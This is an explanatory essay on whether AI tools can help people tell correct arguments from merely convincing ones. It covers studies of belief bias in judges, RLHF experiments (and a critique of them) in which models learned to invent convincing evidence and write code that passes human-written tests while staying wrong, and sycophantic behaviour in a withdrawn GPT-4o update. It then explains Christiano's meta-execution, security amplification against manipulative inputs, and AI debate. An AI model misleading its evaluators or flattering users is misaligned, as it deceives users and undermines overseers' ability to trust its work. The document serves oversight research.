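# Can AI tools help people tell correct arguments from merely convincing ones?

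## The difference between a correct argument and a convincing one

An argument can persuade people without giving them good reason to believe its conclusion. Scholars of logic and rhetoric have long studied this problem. It is now also a practical problem in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments of their answers, and people can judge an answer that merely sounds right to be as good as one that is right. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided, and several of their proposals amount to tools for judging arguments. Experiments can show how well such tools work on computer code or reading comprehension, but whether they could work at all on moral and philosophical questions is still disputed.

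An argument is correct if it gives good reason to believe its conclusion, whether or not it persuades anyone. It is convincing if it raises its audience's belief in the conclusion. For example, a man with a cold takes a herbal supplement and recovers within a week. Two colleagues have had the same experience, so he concludes that the supplement cures colds. Many people would find this argument convincing because it comes first-hand from someone they know and its premises are all true. But most colds clear up in about a week whatever the patient takes, so the three recoveries would have looked the same if the supplement did nothing. The argument is therefore incorrect, though its conclusion could still be true. Correct arguments also commonly fail to convince, as when a reader cannot follow a sound proof.

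Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), calls an argument "unreasonably compelling" if it persuades without being good evidence for its conclusion. The supplement story is a mild example. Christiano was concerned about arguments from systems more intelligent than any human, which might, in the extreme case, persuade people of almost anything.

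### Readers mark up what they already believe

The difference depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer or argument is right. Ordinary human judges can tell good arguments from bad ones, but their own opinions strongly influence their judgments. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 people in the United States how strongly they believed eight political claims, on subjects such as abortion, fracking and gun control. Each person then read one 75-word argument about each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale. Some arguments offered solid evidence from the existing public debate, some relied on the endorsement of a politician or celebrity, and some undercut themselves by placing a point against the conclusion between two points for it.

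The participants ranked the arguments sensibly, rating good ones 0.79 points above self-undercutting ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. But ratings of the same argument differed by about 1.95 points between readers at opposite ends of the seven-point belief scale, a third more than the largest effect of argument quality.

Other figures for this comparison are higher. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news report on a paper by two of the same researchers, gives "roughly three times" for that paper's first experiment. Deans-Browne and colleagues put an earlier experiment at about 2.5 times. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 112 people, found 1.2 points for belief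 and 0.68 for quality, a ratio of somewhat under two. It would be a mistake to rely on any of these ratios, because they compare the full length of a belief scale with the gap between whatever good and bad arguments the researchers happened to write. Worse bad arguments would have made the ratios smaller.

Hedrih describes a check that avoids this weakness. The researchers wrote left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the self-undercutting arguments using essentially the same sentences, in a different order and with different conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

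Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that quality mattered less to readers who agreed with an argument's conclusion. Belief shifted the ratings up or down but left the difference between good and bad arguments roughly intact. Using prior beliefs to judge an argument isn't necessarily irrational either, as the 2025 follow-up points out. Someone with strong grounds for thinking a claim false has some reason to suspect an argument for it before finding the flaw. The studies also measured ratings of quality, not changes of mind, so they don't strictly show which arguments convinced anyone, though ratings are what matter for AI training.

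### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, often by picking the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. This procedure can reward truth only as far as the judges can recognise it. If they favour answers that agree with them, the reward model will score such answers higher, and evidence suggests they do. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Researchers call the resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear sycophancy.

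Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure the damage on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish between whether an answer is right, whether a person with limited time would judge it right, and whether the reward model would score it as right. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score. They hypothesized that this would also increase human approval but not correctness.

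Testing this requires ground truth, a known right answer to check a judge's verdict against, so Wen and colleagues chose two tasks that have it. In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, picked one and argued for it. Three to five readers without a time limit had already settled the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average. The reading answers were judged by 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per question. The programs were judged by 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

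For the reading task, the team trained against two reward models, one built from human judgments of the same kind of argument and the other from users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For the programming task, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human judges mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and reward | Approval by judges | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
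|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The judges used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model than on the others, so laziness does not explain the errors.

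The judges' comments suggest what RLHF changed. Before it, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, and in one case began by arguing for one option and finished by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were coherent. It invented evidence both before and after, but the later inventions were more convincing. One judge, shown made-up economic statistics supporting a wrong answer, wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that people think of writing. One wrong program passed every test its judge devised but only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests.

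Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly picked out programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

### What later work found

The result now needs a large qualification, because the experiment's code had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found them while trying to build on the experiment, and describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) to a few hundred. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened passages. The reward model received only the question,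 the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage. The model under training therefore usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model, unable to check the answers, could reward only plausibility.

The three researchers repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could take in that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. They then went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, as one would expect, but the original pattern did not return. Missing text therefore does not fully explain the pattern, which seems to depend on details of the model or the prompt that nobody has identified.

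Their re-run covers one of the three settings in the table, and they did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, but they did not test how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation. That fairly describes the conditions many hurried judges face, but it is a weaker defence of a paper that presented its set-up as a standard pipeline and did not mention the truncation.

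The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Real people with the passage available did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models is no longer supported in the setting that Chandna and colleagues re-ran, and it looks doubtful in the others. The faulty version may still be informative about a different situation, where the judge has no access to the truth and can reward only what sounds right. A person assessing an unfamiliar philosophical argument may be in a similar position.

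Chandna and colleagues agree that the general risk is real and say it has already appeared in commercial systems that companies optimised on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. The usual example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and soon withdrew because it flattered users excessively. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a user told the updated model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the reply began, "That's incredibly powerful." *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides experimental evidence. It compares a model before and after RLHF and reports that the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) also became more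 frequent after RLHF.

### Why a proof can be checked and a moral argument cannot

All of these measurements needed a standard for a good answer that was separate from the approval being tested. Mathematics supplies the firmest one. In a proof written out in full, each line must follow from earlier lines by a rule from a fixed list, so a computer program can check the lines one at a time, and eloquence doesn't affect the result. Deans-Browne and colleagues argue that, in logic generally, the quality of a formal argument depends only on its form, whereas the quality of an everyday argument depends on its content, and the criterion for calling it good is unclear. Without a clear criterion, their laboratory asked 49 people to compare the good and bad arguments in its experiments to verify that the good ones were better.

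A moral argument can be logically valid. For example, someone might argue that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit, that factory farming does this, and that factory farming is therefore wrong. A program could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but that would settle very little, because people who reject the conclusion reject one of the premises, and no list of rules decides whether the benefit is small or how much an animal's suffering matters. Mathematics also has unproved starting points, but mathematicians largely agree on which ones a given proof may use, and knowing what follows from them is worthwhile even for someone who doubts them.

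Most tasks in AI experiments fall somewhere between these cases. The ground truth in the reading task was a more careful human judgment, which works well enough because people who read a story without hurrying mostly agree about what happened in it. Long reflection does not provide a similar ground truth for ethics, because people who have reflected on ethics for decades still disagree and nobody has an independent way of telling which of them is right. Experimenters therefore cannot count how often a tool leads judges to the right answer about what humans owe to animals, as they can for questions about a story.

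Christiano began to describe the problem in blog posts in 2016, and much of the later discussion grew out of his exchanges with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI. Christiano's proposal, meta-execution, splits an argument into small parts and gives them to many copies of an agent, none of which needs to see the whole. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning. A more modest idea is an assistant that reads alongside a person and flags errors and manipulation. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most experiments on such aids had not tested them on misleading errors, the kind that matters here. Better experiments would not answer Dai's objection that nobody should trust any such tool on philosophical questions until people understand what makes philosophical reasoning good.

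## Meta-execution, which splits an argument into small parts

A trick, a threat or a disturbing thought experiment can make almost anyone judge badly, and an AI system that learns to imitate people, or to win their approval, inherits this weakness. To address this, Christiano wanted to take one fairly sensible agent, either a person or a model trained on a person, and combine many copies of it into a group that would be harder to fool than any single copy.

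### Many copies of one agent

Amplification means building a more capable or more robust system out of many copies of a weaker agent. The easiest version to picture is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person has limited time to answer a question but can pass subquestions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. To decide whether the Spanish flu helped cause the Great Depression, the person might ask one copy when each event began and another how the flu affected the workforce, then base an answer on their replies.

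HCH is an idealization, since the tree of copies grows far too large to run. Christiano's plan was to approximate it in stages. Developers would build a small group of copies, train a fast model to imitate the group's answers, build a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games such as Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a neural network to imitate the result of that search, and uses the improved network to look further ahead.

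Using many copies of an agent protects against random faults more easily than against misleading arguments. If an agent goes wrong at random on one day in a million, a large group of copies will very rarely contain more than one faulty member at a time, and the others can overrule it. But an argument that persuades one copy to do something foolish will persuade ten copies just as well. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of combining copies so that inputs that make the group behave badly are harder to find than inputs that mislead one copy.

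### How the copies divide the work

In HCH, the person at the top still reads the whole question, so a manipulative argument in it can sway them before they delegate anything. Meta-execution controls what each copy sees. Its basic unit is a message, which contains text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A copy that receives "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" sees how the question relates the three pointers, but not what they point to. Messages linked by pointers form a tree, which can hold an input of any length.

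A copy working on a message can do four things:

- look at another part of the tree by following a pointer;
- spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it;
- ask an agent a question, which may itself contain pointers, and see the answer;
- reply, which ends its own work and sends its answer back to whoever asked.

The process begins with one agent and a general message, roughly "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The input comes from outside, and the state holds whatever the system remembers. Christiano called this "a level of indirection". Donovan asked about it on the forum LessWrong, guessing that without it the tree would start from the specific question someone wants answered. He also guessed that the indirection mainly serves security, while the rest of the scheme mainly serves capability. That fits Christiano's purpose, since a first agent that had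 to read the specific question would also read any manipulation in it.

Nothing in the system changes once it exists. If an agent asks for a sorted version of the list [purple], it gets a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] stays as it was. Similarly, when agent A answers a question, the system keeps A as it was beforehand and adds a second agent, A′, which remembers the exchange. Later questions can go to either agent.

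Christiano took this from functional programming, a style in which programs compute new values instead of altering old ones. When parts of a program can alter shared data, they must all follow conventions about what they may alter and when, and the copies would have to know those conventions from the start. If nothing ever changes, a copy only has to answer the question in front of it accurately and helpfully, and people already have a working sense of what that involves.

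Each computation also has a budget of operations, which might be 10⁹ for the first agent. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation. An agent that asks a question must give part of its budget to the agent that answers, which can return whatever it doesn't use. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, even if only to say that it needs more.

The group's final answer is a tree of messages, so the system turns it into ordinary text through a series of increasingly narrow questions. These go from what the first character is, to what its code number is, to whether that number is zero or even, until every reply is a yes or a no.

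Suppose the copies must judge the earlier argument that factory farming is wrong because it causes great suffering for a small benefit. [a] and [b] stand for the premises, and [x] stands for the conclusion. The first agent receives the question "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without reading the statements themselves. It asks a new agent what form [a] has. That agent reads the first premise and replies, "everything with property [p] has property [q]", using [p] to stand for "causes great suffering for a small benefit" and [q] for "is wrong". Another new agent reads the second premise and replies, "[s] has property [r]". A third reads the conclusion and replies, "[t] has property [u]".

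The first agent now has the structure of the argument. It can see that the conclusion follows if [s] is the same thing as [t], [p] the same property as [r], and [q] the same property as [u], so it gives each comparison to a fresh agent. Comparing [p] with [r] is the hardest, because an argument can mislead by using "great suffering" in a weak sense in one premise and a strong sense in the other. The agent doing it can divide the comparison again, into one about suffering and one about benefit. If the agents report that every pair matches, the first agent replies "yes" without having learned that the argument was about farming. No other agent has read more than one sentence of the argument or a pair of phrases.

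Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people rate an argument more highly when they already believe its conclusion. This procedure could avoid that bias, because an agent that has not opened [x] cannot tell whether it believes the conclusion. But the procedure has only established that the conclusion follows from the premises. However finely the copies divide the first premise, one of them will probably have to rely on an intuition about suffering to decide whether that premise is true.

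Christiano worked through a lower-level example in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a critical reply to his scheme that Dai posted in 2018. Dai asked how copies would work out the meaning of a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still. In Christiano's answer, a copy receives a pointer to the list of words and tries every way of cutting the list in two. For each cut, it asks other copies what each half could mean, and they divide the halves in the same way. It then asks which pairs of meanings make sense together.

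He expected the less obvious reading to be hard to reach. The copies might need to search a very large database of English usage, or deliberately look for nearby meanings that a writer could have confused with the plain one. He also noted that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow, and proposed spreading the work over the stages of training. An early group might divide single sentences into words. A model trained on that group could then handle whole sentences more safely, so a later group of its copies would only need to divide a thousand-word message into sentences.

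### Measuring how hard an attack is to find

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, which roughly means not doing even approximately what people want. Each round of amplification should multiply this difficulty, because adding a fixed amount each time would take too many rounds. The starting agent also has to be fairly secure, because if random inputs often mislead it, combining copies of it is unlikely to add much security.

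His basic reason for optimism is that an attacker controls only the original input. Most copies see messages that other copies wrote, and those copies try not to mislead them, so the attacker has to overcome their efforts too.

In a later essay, he made the idea more exact. Suppose every question has some level of complexity, and a group answers a complex question by dividing it into simpler ones until it reaches foundational questions, which have complexity k⁰ and are too simple to divide. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent, meaning the simplest question that misleads it. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can divide any such question into pieces that are each too simple to mislead an agent. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. A group made of such groups would be harder still to attack, and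 after enough rounds, no attacker could produce a question complex enough to work.

If this worked, any input below the threshold would be safe, however intelligent its author. People would want that protection before reading arguments by a system much smarter than themselves.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He would choose among many strategies, such as typing random characters or asking about something in his own life. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this process produces the question Q. Its complexity is then

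k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and a 40-bit question turns up about once in 2⁴⁰ (roughly 1.1 trillion) draws. A question that would easily occur to him therefore counts as simple.

The most important strategy, which he uses half the time, is to pick a random question, imagine answering it, and take one of the subquestions that come up. A subquestion shared by many questions is therefore more likely to be drawn. For example, "when did [a] happen?" could come up when someone asks whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu.

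Suppose that several questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on each have N subquestions, and that Q′ is among the subquestions of every one. The process reaches Q′ by way of any particular Qi with probability ½ × µ(Qi) × 1/N. Adding these up, and allowing for the other strategies that might also produce Q′, gives

µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qi)/2N.

Now suppose that 1,024 questions share the subquestion, and that each has a complexity of 40 bits and 16 subquestions. The questions' probabilities add up to 2¹⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻³⁰. Dividing by 2N = 32 = 2⁵ gives 2⁻³⁵. The subquestion is therefore at least 32 times as likely to be drawn as any one of the questions, and its complexity is at most about 35 bits, five fewer than theirs.

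| Number of 40-bit questions sharing the subquestion | Upper limit on the subquestion's complexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits |
| 32 | 40 bits |
| 1,024 | 35 bits |
| 32,768 | 30 bits |

The table shows that division helps only when a subquestion leaves out enough of the original question that nobody could easily guess where it came from. With 16 subquestions per question, each subquestion has to leave out more than five bits. Division would not help if a copy passed the whole manipulative argument along in its subquestion, because hardly any other question would lead to the same subquestion.

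Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and hoped someone would find a better one. The inequality also covers only a single division, while the full argument needs every question above the foundational level to divide into parts that are all simpler. He did not prove that they do.

He estimated how complex an attack would have to be to work on a careful person, by which he meant a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist briefed on every known problem. One person writing a test question every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspected that deliberately choosing suspicious questions would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, which would make it feasible to test whether 10⁸ random questions include an attack. He guessed that they would not, but he felt "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰ and did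 not know where in between the attacks would begin.

These figures are guesses, and they correspond to only about 27 and 100 bits. By the usual rough estimate, English carries one bit of information per letter, so 100 bits is a sentence of about twenty words. A page of argument from a superhuman system is far more than Christiano was willing to trust a careful reader with, so the pieces have to be very small.

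The scheme also needs the group to behave well whenever its members do, and Christiano conceded in the discussion with Dai that this is not guaranteed: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." His example is a group in which one copy asks what the user wants and another asks the innocent-sounding question of which behavior is best according to the answer. The second question turns an imperfect description of the user's values into the goal, and a system that pursues that goal has no reason to let the user correct the description. Christiano would instead have the second copy ask what it should do, given that the description is its best guess about the user's values.

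A critic raised a related problem in 2018. Meta-execution is flexible enough to run any computer program, so an attacker might write an input that works as a program and makes the group compute whatever the attacker likes. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software by chaining together harmless fragments of its own code. Each copy would see only one unremarkable step, which might make the attack harder to notice. Christiano's complexity argument doesn't cover this, because it concerns attacks on individual copies.

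### Magic words and broken intuitions

Christiano tested his reasoning on three imagined weaknesses, claiming only that meta-execution could plausibly fix them. In the simplest case, an agent fails badly whenever it sees or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". The agent doesn't know it has this weakness, so it can't watch out for the phrase, and meta-execution has to protect it without anyone discovering the weakness first.

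In meta-execution, the copies can work out together what the sentence means without any one of them seeing the phrase. A separate copy handles each word and can answer questions about it. Other copies assemble the sentence as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]", where [y] points to "does not satisfy property [z]" and [z] points to "is currently performing action [w]".

A copy might still write the phrase by accident while processing something else, so Christiano would have the copies vary their wording at random. An attacker would then have to create a situation where the copies were likely to write those exact words anyway. This defense only works for unusual phrases. If the agent failed whenever it read "one more", Christiano would regard it as too insecure to start from.

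Another weakness is that people may answer some questions by intuition, within twenty seconds, and be unable to explain why. Most of these answers may be sound, but a few could be very unreliable, and an attacker could build an argument that depends on one of them. Christiano gives the example of a person who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and answers irrationally.

Dividing the question further does not help here, because the intuition has no visible parts. The copies can instead word the question in many randomly varied ways to see whether the answer changes, and compare reactions across a range of similar cases. They can also check an abstract description of the thought experiment for reasons to distrust reactions to it. Finally, they can treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several, so that a single thought experiment cannot settle an important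 decision.

If a person's intuition passes all these tests and is still mistaken, Christiano says it is unclear on what grounds anyone would call it a vulnerability. He adds that this may not be reassuring. In ethics it offers little reassurance, because people in the past had intuitions that some groups of people mattered less than others, and those intuitions were stable across many variations of the case. Most people today think those intuitions were wrong, though varying the wording would not have revealed the mistake.

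### An argument that survives every inspection

Meta-execution's remaining weakness is unreasonably compelling arguments. Handling the words differently doesn't protect against them, because the copies must eventually decide whether an argument is any good. Christiano believed that people could find at least slightly abstract ways of evaluating arguments, like the one for [x], [a] and [b], that would be more accurate than their intuition about the whole argument. He regarded this as largely an empirical question, and thought such evaluation was more likely to prove impossible than to work without improving security.

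To explain why it should improve security, he describes a correct evaluation. Suppose you learn that you will hear an argument from a particular source, evaluate it correctly, knowing the source, and end up believing its conclusion. Then you may as well believe the conclusion now. On this view, an evaluation seems incorrect if a person who fully understood how it worked would not think they should have been persuaded.

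Someone who finds an argument convincing can therefore inspect a record of their own reasoning, with entries such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]." If the record also looks convincing, they could still be wrong in two ways. One of the steps may have contained something unreasonably persuasive. The copies can then divide that step and inspect its parts, much as they divide a sentence into words. Or the person may be wrong to think that this sequence of steps should convince anyone. To check that, they can inspect a record of how they judged the first record, then a record of that inspection, and so on.

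To beat this procedure, an attacker needs an argument that convinces at all of these levels, which Christiano calls a fixed point. If one existed for a false conclusion, further rounds could never make an attack harder than finding that argument. But he found it very hard to think of a plausible example of a plainly wrong argument with this property. He thought that surviving every inspection strongly suggested that an argument was convincing "for endorsed reasons", and he wasn't sure that such an argument should count as unreasonably convincing.

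Incorrect arguments that a person endorses at every level are easier to find if the fault lies in the person's standards of evidence. In the record of his reasoning, the man who credited a herbal supplement with curing his cold argues that three people took it, all three recovered, and so it works. If he believes that repeated recoveries after a treatment show that the treatment works, he will find nothing wrong with this record. If he then asks why he trusts that rule, he may recall that he has followed it many times and things turned out well, which is the same poor kind of evidence.

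Christiano could answer that this man is a bad starting agent. Christiano assumes an agent whose beliefs reliably become more accurate when it hears human arguments. Such a person would eventually ask what would have happened without the supplement, and each level of inspection gives them another chance to ask. Inspection also removes much of what misleads sensible people, because an abstract record doesn't contain a confident tone, vivid detail or sheer length. His claim is quite persuasive for errors that come from how an argument is presented.

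The claim is much weaker for errors in the rules of reasoning, because every inspector is a copy with the same rules. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, one participant applied this problem to translation, arguing that if the whole field of linguistics is wrong about some concept, all the copies will share the mistake, and running them again with random variations won't expose it. Another participant agreed, but thought the copies could recover if someone told them that the final translation was wrong. That may be true of translation, where customers complain, and of medicine, where researchers can run a trial of the supplement, but a person who has accepted a bad moral argument at every level gets no such feedback.

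A skilled persuader can also mislead people using only true premises and valid steps, by leaving out whatever counts against the conclusion. The supplement story, for example, leaves out how quickly colds clear up by themselves. Christiano's account covers this in principle, because the person evaluating the argument knows where it came from and can allow for a source that selects its evidence. But the copies would still have to think of the missing evidence themselves, and a superhuman persuader might leave out evidence they would never think of.

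So the starting agent would accept, by its own considered standards, any argument that survives every inspection. If those standards are sound, that is good evidence that the argument is correct. Christiano wrote that people needed a better understanding of the fixed point, and that it was "certainly not obvious that there is a problem".

### Why meta-execution alone cannot work

In 2016, Christiano wrote that the scheme's biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all. Even if it did, he expected that people would find it hard to tell whether it had made anything more secure. He later added a note to the essay saying that he still considered the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

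The note does not explain why, but Christiano's later essay on complexity suggests that it is probably because some human abilities cannot be split into smaller tasks. A person who has learned French from examples may be able to use that knowledge only when reading whole sentences, an objection Christiano credits to Dai. If every copy sees only a few words, the group may translate worse than one member would alone. Meta-execution by itself therefore cannot turn every capable agent into a group that is both safer and at least as capable, which was Christiano's original goal for it.

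Judging an argument may depend on this kind of ability too. An experienced reader can sense that an argument has a flaw before finding it, sometimes because the conclusion is implausible. Hiding the conclusion behind a pointer prevents this reaction, which can be mere bias but can also be good evidence.

Christiano proposed to keep dividing tasks anyway and accept the losses. The copies would be equivalent to an overseer who could answer only the billion or so most common questions (about 30 bits of complexity). After enough rounds, this overseer might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. The group would have to recover the lost knowledge from reference works, databases and human experts, weighing the value of each source against the risk that it would mislead them.

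Meta-execution then depends on whether enough copies of such a limited overseer could still reason their way to any level of intelligence, a property that Christiano calls universality. If they could, the answers to those simple questions would form a small core from which all other reasoning could be built. He thought that finding such a core was an important problem and that solving it would resemble solving metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understood. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messier one learned from humans.

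Christiano had also hoped for evidence from experiments, because people can play the part of the copies without any advanced AI. In one test he suggested, people would evaluate arguments abstractly, and researchers would check whether they did at least as well as people who read the arguments directly. In another, researchers would choose a simple idea and see whether a group could make good decisions without any member ever encountering it, even when an adversary wrote the inputs. He had already spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him more optimistic about the claims in his essay, though he was ambivalent about whether the method was a practical way to automate programming. The research organization Ought later ran an experiment similar to the first test.

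In his 2018 exchange with Dai, Christiano said his optimism came partly from a game in which one person names a task that seems impossible to divide and the other tries to divide it, and that he had found it very hard to get stuck. He hoped for significant progress on a core for meta-execution before very powerful AI arrived, but saw a significant risk that he would become very pessimistic about the "pure" version of his approach.

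Amplification remained in use, and by 2020 several proposals for building safe advanced AI combined it with other kinds of training and oversight. Meta-execution and security amplification, however, largely dropped out of discussion. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, had moved to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him. A reader of the 2016 essay later searched LessWrong for both terms, found a single passing mention in the previous three years, and asked why nobody talked about them. The only reply came from someone who thought the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents and doubted that the bureaucracy would behave well.

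## Debate, in which a second AI attacks the argument

Meta-execution has trouble with arguments that mislead by omission, because the copies must think of the missing evidence themselves. In debate, an opponent has an incentive to point it out. If one AI system argues that a herbal supplement cured three colds, a second system can tell the judge that most colds clear up within a week without treatment. The judge then only has to recognise a good objection, which is usually easier than coming up with one.

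In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. They regarded it as closely related to amplification, but it relies less on cooperation between the AIs. The copies in meta-execution try not to mislead one another, whereas each debater tries to defeat the other.

### The rules of the game

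Two agents are given a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge, normally a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps after being told to choose whichever agent said the most useful true thing. Each agent is rewarded only for winning, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Because people have limited time, a reward model could judge most of the debates. After training, the developers don't need to hold debates, since an agent that has learned which answers survive attack can simply give its answer.

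Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali after hearing Bob's first statement but Alaska after hearing Alice's objection, so the debate continues until one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up.

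Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through. If she does, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short. The full case for any destination is a tree of points, replies, and replies to those replies, which is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through the tree, and if both agents are strong, each will have chosen the branch that most damages the other's case. Similarly, a novice at Go can't tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two experts have finished the game from there.

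Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They also said debate has one advantage over a courtroom, because nobody assigns either agent a false position to defend.

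To win, the opponent needs to refute only one point in an argument. Irving and colleagues suspected that judges would find this rule unnatural. Someone moved by one emotional point may still believe it after the opponent shows that another point was misleading. The rule also fits badly with arguments that add up several pieces of weak evidence, since each piece is easy to attack. For those, the debaters would have to state how confident they are in each point, and an opponent could attack only overconfidence.

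### What a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary for what is feasible.

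Alone, such a judge can settle only the problems it can solve for itself, a class called P. If one AI system may show it evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. That larger class is NP. Now let Alice make one statement, x, and Bob make one reply, y. Alice wins if she can find a statement that holds up whatever Bob says back:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

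Here q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, and 1 means that the judge sides with Alice. The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every". Each further statement adds another of these symbols and lets the judge settle problems in a higher complexity class. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, as long as both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long, such as finding perfect play in a turn-limited version of Go.

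Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a judge can manage this. Suppose the judge wants to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). The judge can quickly test any one number but could never test them all. So Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range. If these two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on.

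A smaller version uses the sixteen numbers from 0 to 15. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Part that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

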